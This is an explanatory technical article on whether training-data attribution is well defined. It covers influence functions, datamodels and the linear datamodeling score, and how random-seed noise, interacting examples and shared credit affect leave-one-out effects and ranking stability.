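# Is Training-Data Attribution Well Defined? Random Seeds, Interacting Examples and Shared Credit

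## What is training-data attribution meant to measure?

Training-data attribution is the attempt to identify which training examples are responsible for something a machine-learning model does, and how much each one contributed. Given a misclassified photograph or a sentence from a language model, an attribution method usually returns a ranked list of the training images or documents that mattered most, each with a score. Researchers use these scores to debug models, find mislabelled data and choose better training sets. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also mentions using attribution to compensate people who hold rights in the data.

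Statisticians developed influence functions, the best-known attribution tool, in the 1970s to measure how far a single observation moves an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning. The many methods that followed differ greatly in their mathematics and in how much computation they need, but most of them estimate how the model would have behaved if it had been trained without a given example. This counterfactual question may not have a single answer, and to see why, we have to state it exactly.

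### From a dataset to a number

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes machine learning as three steps: choose the training data, run a learning algorithm on them, and evaluate the resulting model. The dataset $D$ contains $n$ examples, each a single item such as a labelled image or a text sequence. The training procedure $T$ takes $D$ and a seed $s$ and produces the model's parameters $\theta$, a list of numbers. The seed stands for all the random choices in a run: the initial weights, the order of the data, the random crops and flips that augment images, and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Everything else, such as the architecture and the learning rate, stays fixed and counts as part of $T$.

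The query $q$ is the input on which someone wants the trained model's behaviour explained. The measurement $m_q(\theta)$ is the one number they read off the model for that query. Chaining the steps together gives a function from data and seed to a number:

$$f(D, s) = m_q(T(D, s)).$$

An attribution score is hard to interpret without knowing which measurement of the model's output it refers to, and researchers can choose among several. For an image classifier, the obvious choice is whether the answer is right or wrong. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a margin, the raw score (logit) of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong ones, because a right-or-wrong measurement discards the model's confidence and suits a linear fit badly. For language models, the usual choice is the loss, which is low when the model finds a text probable. The choice can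 change which examples rank highest. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Kowal and others in which using the loss found examples tied to generic concepts in the query, while a measurement built around the trait of interest recovered that trait more directly.

### Removing examples

The leave-one-out effect of an example $z$ is the change in the measurement when one retrains the model without it:

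$$f(D \setminus \{z\}, s) - f(D, s).$$

The group effect is the same thing for a whole set of examples $G$:

$$f(D \setminus G, s) - f(D, s).$$

If the measurement is a loss, a positive number means that the model does worse on the query without the example, so the example was helping. Some papers subtract the other way round, among them Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, and a reader comparing scores across papers has to check. Both formulas above have the same seed on each side. One could just as well retrain with a fresh seed, or average over many seeds, and these are different quantities. (*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) has the name "expected leave-some-out" for a group effect averaged over repeated runs.)

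These definitions are concrete, but computing the quantities they define is mostly impractical. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images. With heavily optimised code, Ilyas and colleagues could train a small network on half of them in 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. Even at that pace, leaving out each image in turn would take about ten days for a single seed. Testing every group of images would take far longer, since $n$ examples form $2^n$ possible subsets. Most researchers could not retrain a large language model even a handful of times.

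### Influence functions

Koh and Liang get around the retraining by asking what happens when an example's weight changes by a tiny amount. Suppose training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$ over the dataset. Now give the example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$ instead, where $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on $z$. The new minimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ is a point where the gradient vanishes:

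$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

$$H \, \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The chain rule then carries the movement of the parameters through to the measurement:

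$$\frac{d\, m_q(\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla m_q(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

This is the influence function. It is the derivative of the measurement with respect to the example's weight, and nothing more. In the average loss each example has weight $1/n$, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the estimate of the leave-one-out effect is

$$\frac{1}{n} \, \nabla m_q(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

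The formula no longer has a minus sign because it now describes the effect of reducing an example's weight. This is also why the formula appears in the literature both with and without the sign.

The product is easiest to read from right to left. The example gradient $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ gives the strength and direction of the example's pull on the parameters. This pull is near zero for an example the model already fits well and large for a badly fitted outlier. The inverse Hessian converts the pull into a movement of the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training examples. The parameters barely move in directions that would sharply raise the loss on those examples, and move far in directions that would hardly change it. The query gradient $\nabla m_q(\hat\theta)$ then determines how much this movement changes the measurement. When Koh and Liang left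 the Hessian out of the calculation for a simple classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the query's label appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

A toy example shows the size of the error to expect from the formula. The data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the model is a single number fitted by least squares, which is the mean, 4. The measurement is that number itself. With half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the last data point is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the formula predicts that removing that point shifts the mean by $-6/5 = -1.2$. The actual shift is $-1.5$, from 4 to 2.5. The estimate has the right sign but is 20% too small, and in this example the relative gap shrinks as the dataset grows.

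The derivation requires the loss to be smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and training to have reached that point. Neural networks usually violate these conditions because their loss surfaces have flat and downward-curving directions, and developers rarely train them to convergence. The review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the common fix, which is to replace the Hessian with a Gauss-Newton approximation plus a small damping term, a combination that is always invertible. But Sindlinger and colleagues, citing earlier work by Bae and others, point out that such fixes shift what is being estimated away from the leave-one-out effect.

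In 2017 Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. However, after removing each example, they continued training from the existing weights for another 30,000 steps instead of starting again from new random ones. The test is therefore evidence about whether the derivative is accurate near one particular solution, but not about whether a model trained from scratch would show the same effect.

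One can also compute the derivative without the formula. Ilyas and Engstrom treat the dataset as a vector of $n$ weights and differentiate the measurement with respect to that vector through every step of the training run. This does not require a minimum, but the result of training must vary smoothly with these data weights.

### Datamodels and the linear datamodeling score

A datamodel approaches the problem from the other end. It is a simple function that predicts the measurement from a list of which examples were in the training set, without looking at what the examples contain. In the linear version, the prediction for a subset $S$ of the dataset is a constant plus one coefficient for each example present:

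$$g(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i.$$

To find the coefficients, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and recorded the margin on every query. They then fitted a regression with a penalty that pushes the coefficients of irrelevant examples to zero. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the attribution score of example $i$. It is roughly the average amount by which the measurement rises when that example is included in a random half of the data. This resembles a leave-one-out effect with the sign reversed, but the two can differ because leave-one-out keeps all the other examples in the training set.

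The field's standard metric, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), uses the same idea. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *TRAK*. For each query, the experimenter draws random training subsets of a fixed size and predicts the measurement for each subset by adding up the scores of its examples, signed to describe the effect of including an example. The experimenter then retrains on each subset, usually with several seeds, and averages the measurement over those seeds. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the retrained averages, averaged over queries. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that the LDS has errors of its own, because using too few seeds pulls it towards zero.

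### Three assumptions in one phrase

People who work with these scores speak of "the influence of this example" on a prediction as if it were a property of the example, like the size of an image file. In doing so, they take three things for granted.

The phrase "the model without this example" refers to a specific model only if training on the same data always gives the same model. Papers often build this assumption into their notation. Park and colleagues, for example, remark in a footnote that training is random in many settings, but they treat it as deterministic to keep the symbols simple and return to the randomness later. In practice, a developer can train a classifier twice on the same photographs and find that one run labels a blurry picture a cat while the other labels it a dog. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that removing one example from a large dataset barely shifts the range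 of likely outcomes, so this variation can easily hide the effect that an attribution score is supposed to measure.

It also assumes that separate effects add up, so that the effect of removing ten documents is the sum of ten leave-one-out effects. Linear datamodels assume this by construction, and influence functions do so because they are first-order approximations. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, show that for a test prediction or test loss, the influence estimate for a group is exactly the sum of the estimates for its members. The LDS also assumes additivity when it turns a set of scores into a prediction for a subset, as *Daunce* (2025), a paper on another attribution method, states explicitly. Additivity often fails when one document defines a technical term and another uses it. Neither teaches the model much alone,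 so removing either one loses most of what the pair provided. It also fails for the mean of the five numbers above. Removing the 4 leaves the mean unchanged and removing the 10 lowers it by 1.5, but removing both lowers it by 2 rather than 1.5.

Finally, the phrase assumes that credit can be divided among examples that could replace one another. Koh and colleagues describe a worrying case, a cluster of examples where removing any one would hardly change the model but removing all of them would change it a great deal. An everyday example is a news report that appears on two websites. If we delete either copy, the model still answers from the other, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect near zero, even though deleting both would remove the answer.

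This is another case in which effects don't add up, since removing either copy alone has no effect and removing both has a large one. But even if retraining took no compute and added no noise, knowing these effects exactly wouldn't tell us how much credit for the answer each website should get. Somebody has to choose a rule for that. Equal shares seem hard to argue with for exact copies, but the right rule is much less clear for one original report and forty loose paraphrases of it.

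## Is the effect of removing one example larger than the effect of changing the seed?

If a researcher retrains a classifier without one photograph, the result she measures will almost certainly change. It would also change if she kept the photograph and used a different random seed. Before she can attribute the change to the photograph, she has to know how large the photograph's effect is compared with the training noise.

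### How many runs one removal takes

The expected effect $\Delta$ is the leave-one-out effect averaged over seeds, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measurement over seeds. The signal-to-noise ratio of the removal is $|\Delta|/\sigma$.

Suppose the noise from changing the seed has a standard deviation $\sigma$ that is 20 times the effect of removing the photograph. The researcher trains once with the photograph and once without it, using a different seed each time. Both runs contribute noise, so their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, about 28 times the effect. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped, the difference will have the wrong sign about 49% of the time.

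Averaging helps, but slowly. With $k$ runs in each arm of the experiment (with the photograph and without it), the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$. For the estimate to lie two standard errors from zero, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, she needs

$$k = 2\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 = 2 \times (2 \times 20)^2 = 3{,}200$$

runs per arm, or 6,400 in total, to measure one photograph. Even this is a little optimistic. It puts the true effect exactly at the threshold, so bad luck will push the estimate below it half the time. For an 80% chance of clearing the threshold she would need about 6,300 runs per arm.

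On CIFAR-10, leaving out each image once would take about ten days on one processor, and repeating this 3,200 times would take about 86 years. A researcher who measures many images can use one large pool of full-data runs as the baseline for all of them. This reduces the requirement to as few as 1,600 runs per image, which would still take about 43 years.

### Sharing seeds between the arms

A cheaper design uses the same seeds in both arms. Each run without the photograph then has a partner with the same initial weights, the same data order and the same augmentation. If $\rho$ is the correlation between partners, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and the number of runs shrinks by the factor $1-\rho$:

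| Noise ÷ effect | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| 20 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 320 | 32 |
| 100 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 8,000 | 800 |

(The entries are seeds per arm for an estimate two standard errors from zero.)

The experimenter can choose the seeds but not the correlation between paired runs, and she can lose some of that correlation by accident. If she deletes the photograph from the file list, the shuffling routine may move all the other images to different batches, and the two runs then have little in common from the first step. If she instead leaves the photograph in place and sets its weight in the loss to zero, the runs are identical until the photograph's batch comes up, when one update differs slightly. How similar they remain depends on whether training damps or amplifies that difference.

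### A small change can act like a new seed

The most detailed evidence comes from image classifiers. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained hundreds of thousands of networks, mostly small residual networks on CIFAR-10. In one experiment he gave the initial weights, the data order and the augmentation separate seeds, so that he could vary one and hold the other two fixed.

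In short training, each source of randomness added roughly its own share of the variance, as one would expect. After one epoch (one pass through the data), varying a single source gave 25 to 40% less variance in test accuracy than varying all three. After 64 epochs, varying one source gave about as much variance as varying all three. The standard deviation was 0.158% when only the initial weights varied and 0.160% when all three sources did, a difference that was not statistically significant with 4,000 runs of each kind.

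Jordan's explanation is that training is so sensitive to its starting conditions that any disturbance is enough to produce the full spread. Fixing two sources of randomness therefore need not remove any variance, as it would if their effects simply added up. To test this, he multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start and repeated the run with everything else unchanged. After 128 epochs, the disturbed and undisturbed networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data or only the numerical precision of the first step had a similar effect. Summers and Dinneen had reported the same kind of sensitivity in 2021.

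Removing an example is also a small disturbance. In Jordan's batches of 500 images, it takes away one five-hundredth of one update in each epoch. In long training, a removal therefore probably changes the run about as much as a new seed would, though Jordan didn't test removals. He disturbed the weight at the start, whereas a removed example has no effect until its batch arrives, and he found that later disturbances cause less disagreement. But that batch arrives in the first of 128 epochs, which is still very early in the run.

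His disagreement rates also allow a rough estimate of $\rho$, the correlation between the predictions of two runs that share a seed when one of them is disturbed. Such pairs disagreed on 5.14% of predictions, against 5.19% for runs with different seeds, so $\rho$ is only about 0.01 and sharing seeds would cut the 3,200 runs to about 3,170. In his short trainings, the rates were 7.0 to 7.5% against about 8.5%, which puts $\rho$ between 0.12 and 0.18. These figures are for the predicted class, and a smoother measurement such as the loss could stay correlated for longer.

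Removing the photograph may still have a small expected effect, meaning a shift in the average over seeds. But a single pair of runs is almost useless for detecting it, even with a shared seed, because most of the difference between the two models would have appeared after any other tiny change.

### Noise on one query and noise on average

Jordan also found that the seed hardly matters for a model's overall quality. Across 60,000 runs of 64 epochs, test accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149%, and some seeds beat others by more than a percentage point. But when he split the 10,000 test images in half, seeds that did well on one half were barely more likely to do well on the other. The best quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02% above average on the second.

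The reason is that errors on different images are close to independent. If each image $i$ has its own error rate $\varepsilon_i$ over seeds, and the errors behave like separate biased coins, the variance of accuracy on $n$ test images is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145%, close to the 0.149% that Jordan measured. From the small excess, he estimated that accuracy on the whole distribution of images, rather than one finite test set, would have a standard deviation of only 0.033%.

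This doesn't help much with attribution, where the query is usually one image or one piece of text, so random differences between runs can't average out across many examples. Models classified one of Jordan's test images correctly in 36.2% of the 60,000 runs, so whether a particular model gets that image right depends heavily on the seed.

The amount of noise also varies widely between training setups. A regularised linear model, whose loss has a single lowest point, had a standard deviation below 0.01% in test accuracy. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT on a small paraphrase task, he estimated a whole-distribution standard deviation of 0.21% for the smaller one and 2.08% for the larger. Removing data augmentation lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 87.5%, as did removing 80% of the training images, but the networks trained without augmentation varied 3.5 times as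 much. A signal-to-noise ratio measured in one setup is therefore weak evidence about the ratio in another.

### Testing every removal in a small dataset

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) used training sets small enough to test the removal of every image. One had 150 handwritten digits from three classes of MNIST, and the other had 500 CIFAR-10 images. With 900 and 500 test images respectively, this gave 135,000 and 250,000 pairs of a training image and a test image.

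For each training image, they retrained a network with two convolutional layers, setting that image's loss to zero. They did 10 runs and kept the weights from each of the last five epochs, which gave them 50 models without the image to compare with 50 trained on all the images. They varied the initial weights between runs in one version of the experiment, and in the other they fixed the initial weights and varied how the images were divided into batches.

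They then ran a t-test on every pair. The test divides the average change in the query's loss by an estimate of its standard error, and the p-value is the probability of a ratio at least this large if the true average effect were zero. These are the means over all pairs:

| Training set | Varied initial weights | Varied batches |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST images | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | 0.692 | 0.487 |

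(The full list of results in the same paper has 0.623 for what appears to be the same experiment as the last cell.) Nguyen and colleagues conclude that noise often swamps the effect of a single example, and that the initial weights are the larger source of that noise.

Jordan's long runs seem to contradict the second conclusion, since any one source of randomness was enough in those runs. The difference is probably due to training length. With batches of 32, the MNIST networks trained for about 75 updates and the CIFAR-10 networks for about 480, compared with 6,400 in Jordan's 64-epoch runs. The choice of source also mattered in his short runs.

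### What a mean p-value can show

When an effect is exactly zero and the test is sound, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. A mean of 0.025 therefore implies that nearly every training image had a detectable effect on nearly every query, at least when training started from that one set of initial weights. A mean of 0.331 is harder to interpret because it could come from clear effects in a third of the image-query pairs and none in the rest, or from weak effects in all of them. The distribution of p-values is more useful than the mean here, and Nguyen and colleagues found some low-noise pairs in all their experiments with the two-layer network.

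The mean p-value of 0.692 is odd, because the mean should be near 0.5 even if there were no effects at all. The formula for the test may be responsible. It compares each of the 50 models in one arm with each of the 50 in the other and treats the 2,500 comparisons as independent, although they come from only 20 training runs. This makes the standard error too small and the p-values too low. However, the formula could also make the p-values too high, because it compares models with different initial weights even though the two arms used the same set of initial weights. If models that started from the same weights stayed similar, the formula overstates the noise in the average difference and raises the p-values, which would fit a mean above 0.5. The exact p-values are therefore poor measures of how noisy each setting was.

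A high p-value also isn't evidence that an effect is zero. In the earlier example, where the noise is 20 times the effect, training 50 independent models per arm gives a standard error of $0.2\sigma$, four times the effect. A valid test at the 5% level would detect the effect only about 6% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate. With enough runs, the same effect would produce a tiny p-value. Because the p-value depends on the number of runs as well as the signal-to-noise ratio, a reader who wants the ratio needs the estimated effect and the training noise.

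### Does a larger model make it worse?

Nguyen and colleagues report that attribution becomes less reliable as models grow more complex. Their clearest contrast is on MNIST with varied batches, where the mean p-value for retraining rose from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.786 for a vision transformer. The transformer had almost no stable pairs, and its mean p-value on CIFAR-10 was 0.777.

The models in this comparison differ in more than size, though. The transformer was already pretrained, and the researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The transformer had about 598,000 trainable parameters, slightly fewer than their three-layer convolutional network. It classified about 89% of the CIFAR-10 queries correctly, compared with 36 to 38% for the two-layer network.

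The step from two convolutional layers to three is a cleaner comparison, but the paper's summary compares a two-layer MNIST result with varied batches (0.025) to a three-layer result (0.370) that is listed under varied initial weights in the full results. When initial weights are varied for both, the mean hardly changes, going from 0.331 to 0.370 on MNIST and from 0.692 to 0.687 on CIFAR-10. The experiments show that a fine-tuned transformer can be very noisy at this scale, but they don't show that model size is the cause.

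### Noisy or broken?

Nguyen and colleagues also compared retraining with several gradient-based estimates, including influence functions. In the MNIST experiment they present in detail, none of the estimates' averages correlated with the average leave-one-out effect. The agreement improved when they kept only the low-noise pairs, but stayed weak. They advise trusting attribution only for pairs whose effect is large relative to the noise, and not using it where no such pairs exist.

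Mlodozeniec and colleagues start from the same low signal-to-noise ratio but are more optimistic. Earlier researchers had found that influence functions predict the results of leave-one-out retraining badly, and saw this as a failure of influence functions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but not broken. Removing one example has such a small effect that detecting it takes many retrained models, so we should expect a low correlation with only a handful.

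A short calculation shows how strong this point is. Take one query and many removed examples, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true expected effects across those examples. The experimenter retrains $k$ times without each example, using independent seeds, and compares every result with the same baseline. An error in the baseline shifts all the measured effects equally, so it doesn't change the correlation. Even a method that predicted every expected effect perfectly could then reach a correlation of only about

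$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/(k s^2)}}$$

with the measured effects. If the noise is 20 times the spread of effects, this ceiling is 0.05 for one run per removal, 0.33 for 50 runs, 0.71 for 400 and 0.89 for 1,600. A correlation near zero after one retraining says almost nothing about the quality of the method.

However, a useless method would also score near zero on such a noisy target, so noise may explain a low score but doesn't show that the method works. Telling a useful method from a useless one requires averaging over enough runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report an experiment in which common attribution methods approximate the distribution of leave-one-out outcomes well.

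In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) present a version of influence functions that compresses the stored gradients so that it can run on very large models. To test it directly, they trained GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on a task with 1,024 examples. They removed 50 randomly chosen examples one at a time and used 50 paired seeds, which makes 2,550 training runs with one full-data baseline per seed. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, averaged over queries, was 0.397 for their method and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that also uses compressed gradients.

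This is a fairly demanding test because the examples were chosen at random, whereas Koh and Liang's 0.86 came from the most influential examples and from continued training. The 0.397 is also higher than the ceiling of 0.33 calculated above for 50 independent runs at a noise ratio of 20. Rank correlations and ordinary ones aren't quite interchangeable, but this suggests that the effects were larger relative to the noise than in the worked example, or that the paired runs stayed correlated. Either way, single removals had a measurable effect in this setting, and an estimate that takes little compute captured part of it. The correlation could fall short of 1 because of leftover noise or errors in the estimate, and the correlation alone can't separate the two.

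### From a thousand examples to millions

The influence-function estimate of a removal effect carries a factor of $1/n$, because each example makes up a smaller part of a larger dataset. If the effect shrinks at this rate while the training noise stays the same, the number of runs needed to measure it grows with $n^2$. The largest dataset on which Li and colleagues used their method has 3.8 million examples, about 3,700 times as many as the dataset in their retraining test. By this rule, measuring one removal there would take about 14 million times as many runs.

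Neither assumption is secure. An example that is the only source of some fact may have a large effect on a query about that fact, however many unrelated documents are in the training set. And the training noise may change with the amount of data. Nguyen and colleagues varied the size of the MNIST set, with varied initial weights, and found no clear trend in the mean p-value, which was 0.058 for 30 images, 0.714 for 90 and 0.331 for 150. In a sample of 1,000 pairs from the full set of 60,000 images, it was 0.761.

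It is also unclear whether sharing seeds would work better for large language models than it did for Jordan's classifiers. Developers usually train these models for only a few epochs, and runs with few epochs stayed more correlated in Jordan's experiments. But a single pass over a very large corpus can contain far more updates than his longest run, and his results don't show whether epochs or updates matter more. Fine-tuning removes one source of randomness because every run starts from the same pretrained weights, but the larger version of BERT was still very unstable when fine-tuned this way.

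Direct evidence at this scale is scarce because repeated retraining takes so much computation. Li and colleagues judged it infeasible for their models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Instead, they trained the finished model for one more step on the examples their method ranked highest for a query, and measured whether the query's target text became more probable. It did, and in their best settings the increase was larger than with the examples LoGRA chose. Taking one extra step from a finished model avoids most of the training noise. But Nguyen and colleagues found that gradient-based estimates agreed considerably with the effect of one extra step on an example and hardly at all with the effect of retraining without it. Success on the one-step check therefore doesn't show whether a 70-billion-parameter model trained without those examples would have behaved differently.

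## Do the same examples come out on top when training is repeated?

Most people who use attribution scores train one model, score every training example and read the top of the list. They never retrain the model with an example removed. A different random seed would have given them a different list, and how different depends on the attribution method.

A score can change between runs for two reasons. The true effect of removing the example may differ from run to run, and the estimator may make different errors on different models. If $\Delta_i$ is the expected effect of example $i$, its score in the run with seed $s$ is

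$$\text{score}_i(s) = \Delta_i + r_i(s) + b_i + u_i(s).$$

Here $r_i(s)$ is the gap between the single-run effect and the expected effect, $b_i$ is the part of the estimator's error that is the same in every run, and $u_i(s)$ is the part that varies. Only $r$ and $u$ make a ranking unstable. A method with a large $b$ and a small $u$ can give nearly the same wrong ranking in every run, so stability doesn't prove accuracy.

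### Why short lists change more than whole rankings

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They changed the initial weights and the data order, then compared the scores of all training images for each of 200 queries. The table gives the rank correlation over all the images and the share of the top 10% that two rankings have in common, which would be 10% by chance. The last two columns compare scores averaged over 20 models with those averaged over 20 others.

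| Method | Correlation, single models | Top-10% overlap, single models | Correlation, 20-model averages | Top-10% overlap, 20-model averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.050 | 17% | 0.130 | 26% |
| Influence functions | 0.035 | 29% | −0.004 | 29% |
| TracIn | 0.746 | 62% | 0.936 | 82% |
| Representer points | 0.935 | 68% | 0.995 | 93% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.604 | 58% | 0.749 | 87% |
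| Grad-Cos | 0.896 | 62% | 0.991 | 89% |

Grad-Dot takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the query's gradient at the end of training, and Grad-Cos takes the cosine of the angle between them. TracIn adds up these dot products over checkpoints saved during training. Representer point selection compares the training example and the query in the network's last hidden layer.

Grad-Cos puts the 1,000 images in nearly the same order in both runs, yet more than a third of its top 100 changes, because many scores lie close together near the cut-off and a small change can move an image on or off the list. Suppose the scores in two runs follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. The two top-10% lists then share about 69% of their members, and the two top-1% lists only about 54%. An example in the top 1% of the first run is almost always in the top 10% of the second, but one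 that was just inside the top 10% stays there only about 41% of the time.

Influence functions show the opposite pattern, with a correlation near zero but an overlap almost three times the chance level. This may be because some unusual images get large scores in every run, but with a sign that changes unpredictably. Such an image would reach the top of the list in about half the runs, while the sign changes would cancel out in the correlation.

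The leave-one-out row uses no estimator, so its instability comes entirely from $r$, which includes the training noise already described. The gradient-based methods are much more stable than the effects they are supposed to estimate. They may be tracking the expected effects, or they may just be measuring how similar two images are to a network, and that similarity may not change much with the seed.

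K and Søgaard tested this by adding poisoned images to the training data, each with a small trigger and a false label. On MNIST, every method they tested picked out the poisoned images when averaged over 20 models. On CoMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, Grad-Dot and representer points failed, even though their averaged top-10% lists had overlapped by 78% and 83% on the clean dataset.

### The argument over fragility

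In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested the accuracy of influence functions rather than their repeatability. They compared the estimates with the results of Koh and Liang's test, which continues training from the existing weights. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 for a tiny network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without the penalty. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Basu and colleagues attributed this drop partly to the sharper curvature of larger networks, which makes a first-order estimate less accurate.

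Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of network width or depth, so the original trend may partly reflect chance variation between runs. They attributed much of the apparent fragility to the test itself. In their MNIST experiment, the query's loss fluctuated during the continued training, which suggests that the model had left the minimum where the influence formula applies. But their larger networks also gave poor correlations, as Basu and colleagues had found.

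A later benchmark, *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the noisy target explains part of the failure. None of the nine attribution methods it tested on neural networks predicted leave-one-out effects better than chance. But six of them beat chance on the LDS, which uses random subsets of the data instead of single removals, so those six are not useless. Zhu and Cangelosi also cite work by Bae and others in which influence estimates tracked a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which describes an adjustment of the trained model that keeps it close to its existing weights and predictions.

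*Make Every Example Count* (2023) found considerably more stable rankings than K and Søgaard did when it fine-tuned language models twice with different batch sizes, data orders and initial weights. It ranked examples by self-influence, the effect of an example on the model's loss on that same example, which researchers use to find outliers and wrong labels. When the query is the training example itself, the influence estimate is $\nabla L^\top H^{-1} \nabla L$ up to a constant. This expression can't be negative if $H$ is positive definite, so the estimate's sign can't flip from run to run, which probably makes the rankings more stable.

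### Averaging scores over models

K and Søgaard advised researchers to average scores over many trained models. Averaging shrinks $r$ and $u$ and leaves $\Delta$ and $b$ unchanged, so the ranking settles on the expected effects plus whatever error the method makes every time. If the scores from two single models have correlation $c$, and the models are independent and equally noisy, two averages over $m$ models each have correlation

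$$\frac{mc}{1 + (m-1)c}.$$

For TracIn on MNIST, the ordinary (not rank) correlation between single models was 0.811, and the formula predicts that averaging two or three models would raise it to 0.9. For leave-one-out retraining on CoMNIST, the correlation was 0.004, so reaching 0.9 would take about 2,200 models per average, each with its own set of removals. The formula somewhat overestimates the correlation. For TracIn with 20 models per average, it predicts 0.99, but K and Søgaard measured 0.94.

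Averaging can improve accuracy as well as stability. Park and colleagues averaged TRAK scores over 1 to 100 models and found that the LDS rose considerably with the number of models. On CIFAR-2, a cat-and-dog subset of CIFAR-10, scores from a single model had an LDS of only 0.096.

The main obstacle to using many models is having to train each one, store its weights and compute its gradients for the training examples and queries. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, looked for ways to reduce this work. Their dropout ensemble trains a few models and makes many variants of each by randomly switching off different units. In three image experiments, TRAK had a higher LDS with many variants of five trained models than with 25 independent models, which cuts training time by 80%. They also trained one music-generating transformer and fine-tuned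 three small LoRA adapters on it. The adapters matched five independent models with about 78% less training time, 61% less time computing scores and 80% fewer stored parameters.

These experiments measured agreement with retrained models, and they don't show whether a new seed would give the same list. Variants of one model share its starting weights and training history. With $I$ trained models and $D$ variants of each, the variance of the averaged score is roughly

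$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{variant}}}{ID}.$$

Adding more dropout variants reduces only the estimator's error. Dropout helps so much with so few models that a good part of the error probably came from the estimator. The remaining differences between runs will shrink only with more training runs.

### Two removals with the same average

Averaging over repeated training runs gives a stable ranking of examples by expected effect. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) argues that the expected effect isn't always the right basis for a ranking.

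Panda and colleagues first trained a small network on a subset of MNIST several times, changing only the shuffling, and compared the images that each method selected. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either. Two lists of ten with five images in common score one third. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all had low consistency. In one comparison, the researchers swapped only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. One of these images got a high score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

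They then give a case in which removing either of two images has the same average effect, so how to rank them depends on what the developer plans to do. Removing the first image raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run. Removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the other nine, which also averages 0.1 points. A developer who will retrain only once and wants a sure gain should remove the first image. One who will train ten models and keep the best should remove the second, because there is a 65% chance that at least one run gains the full point.

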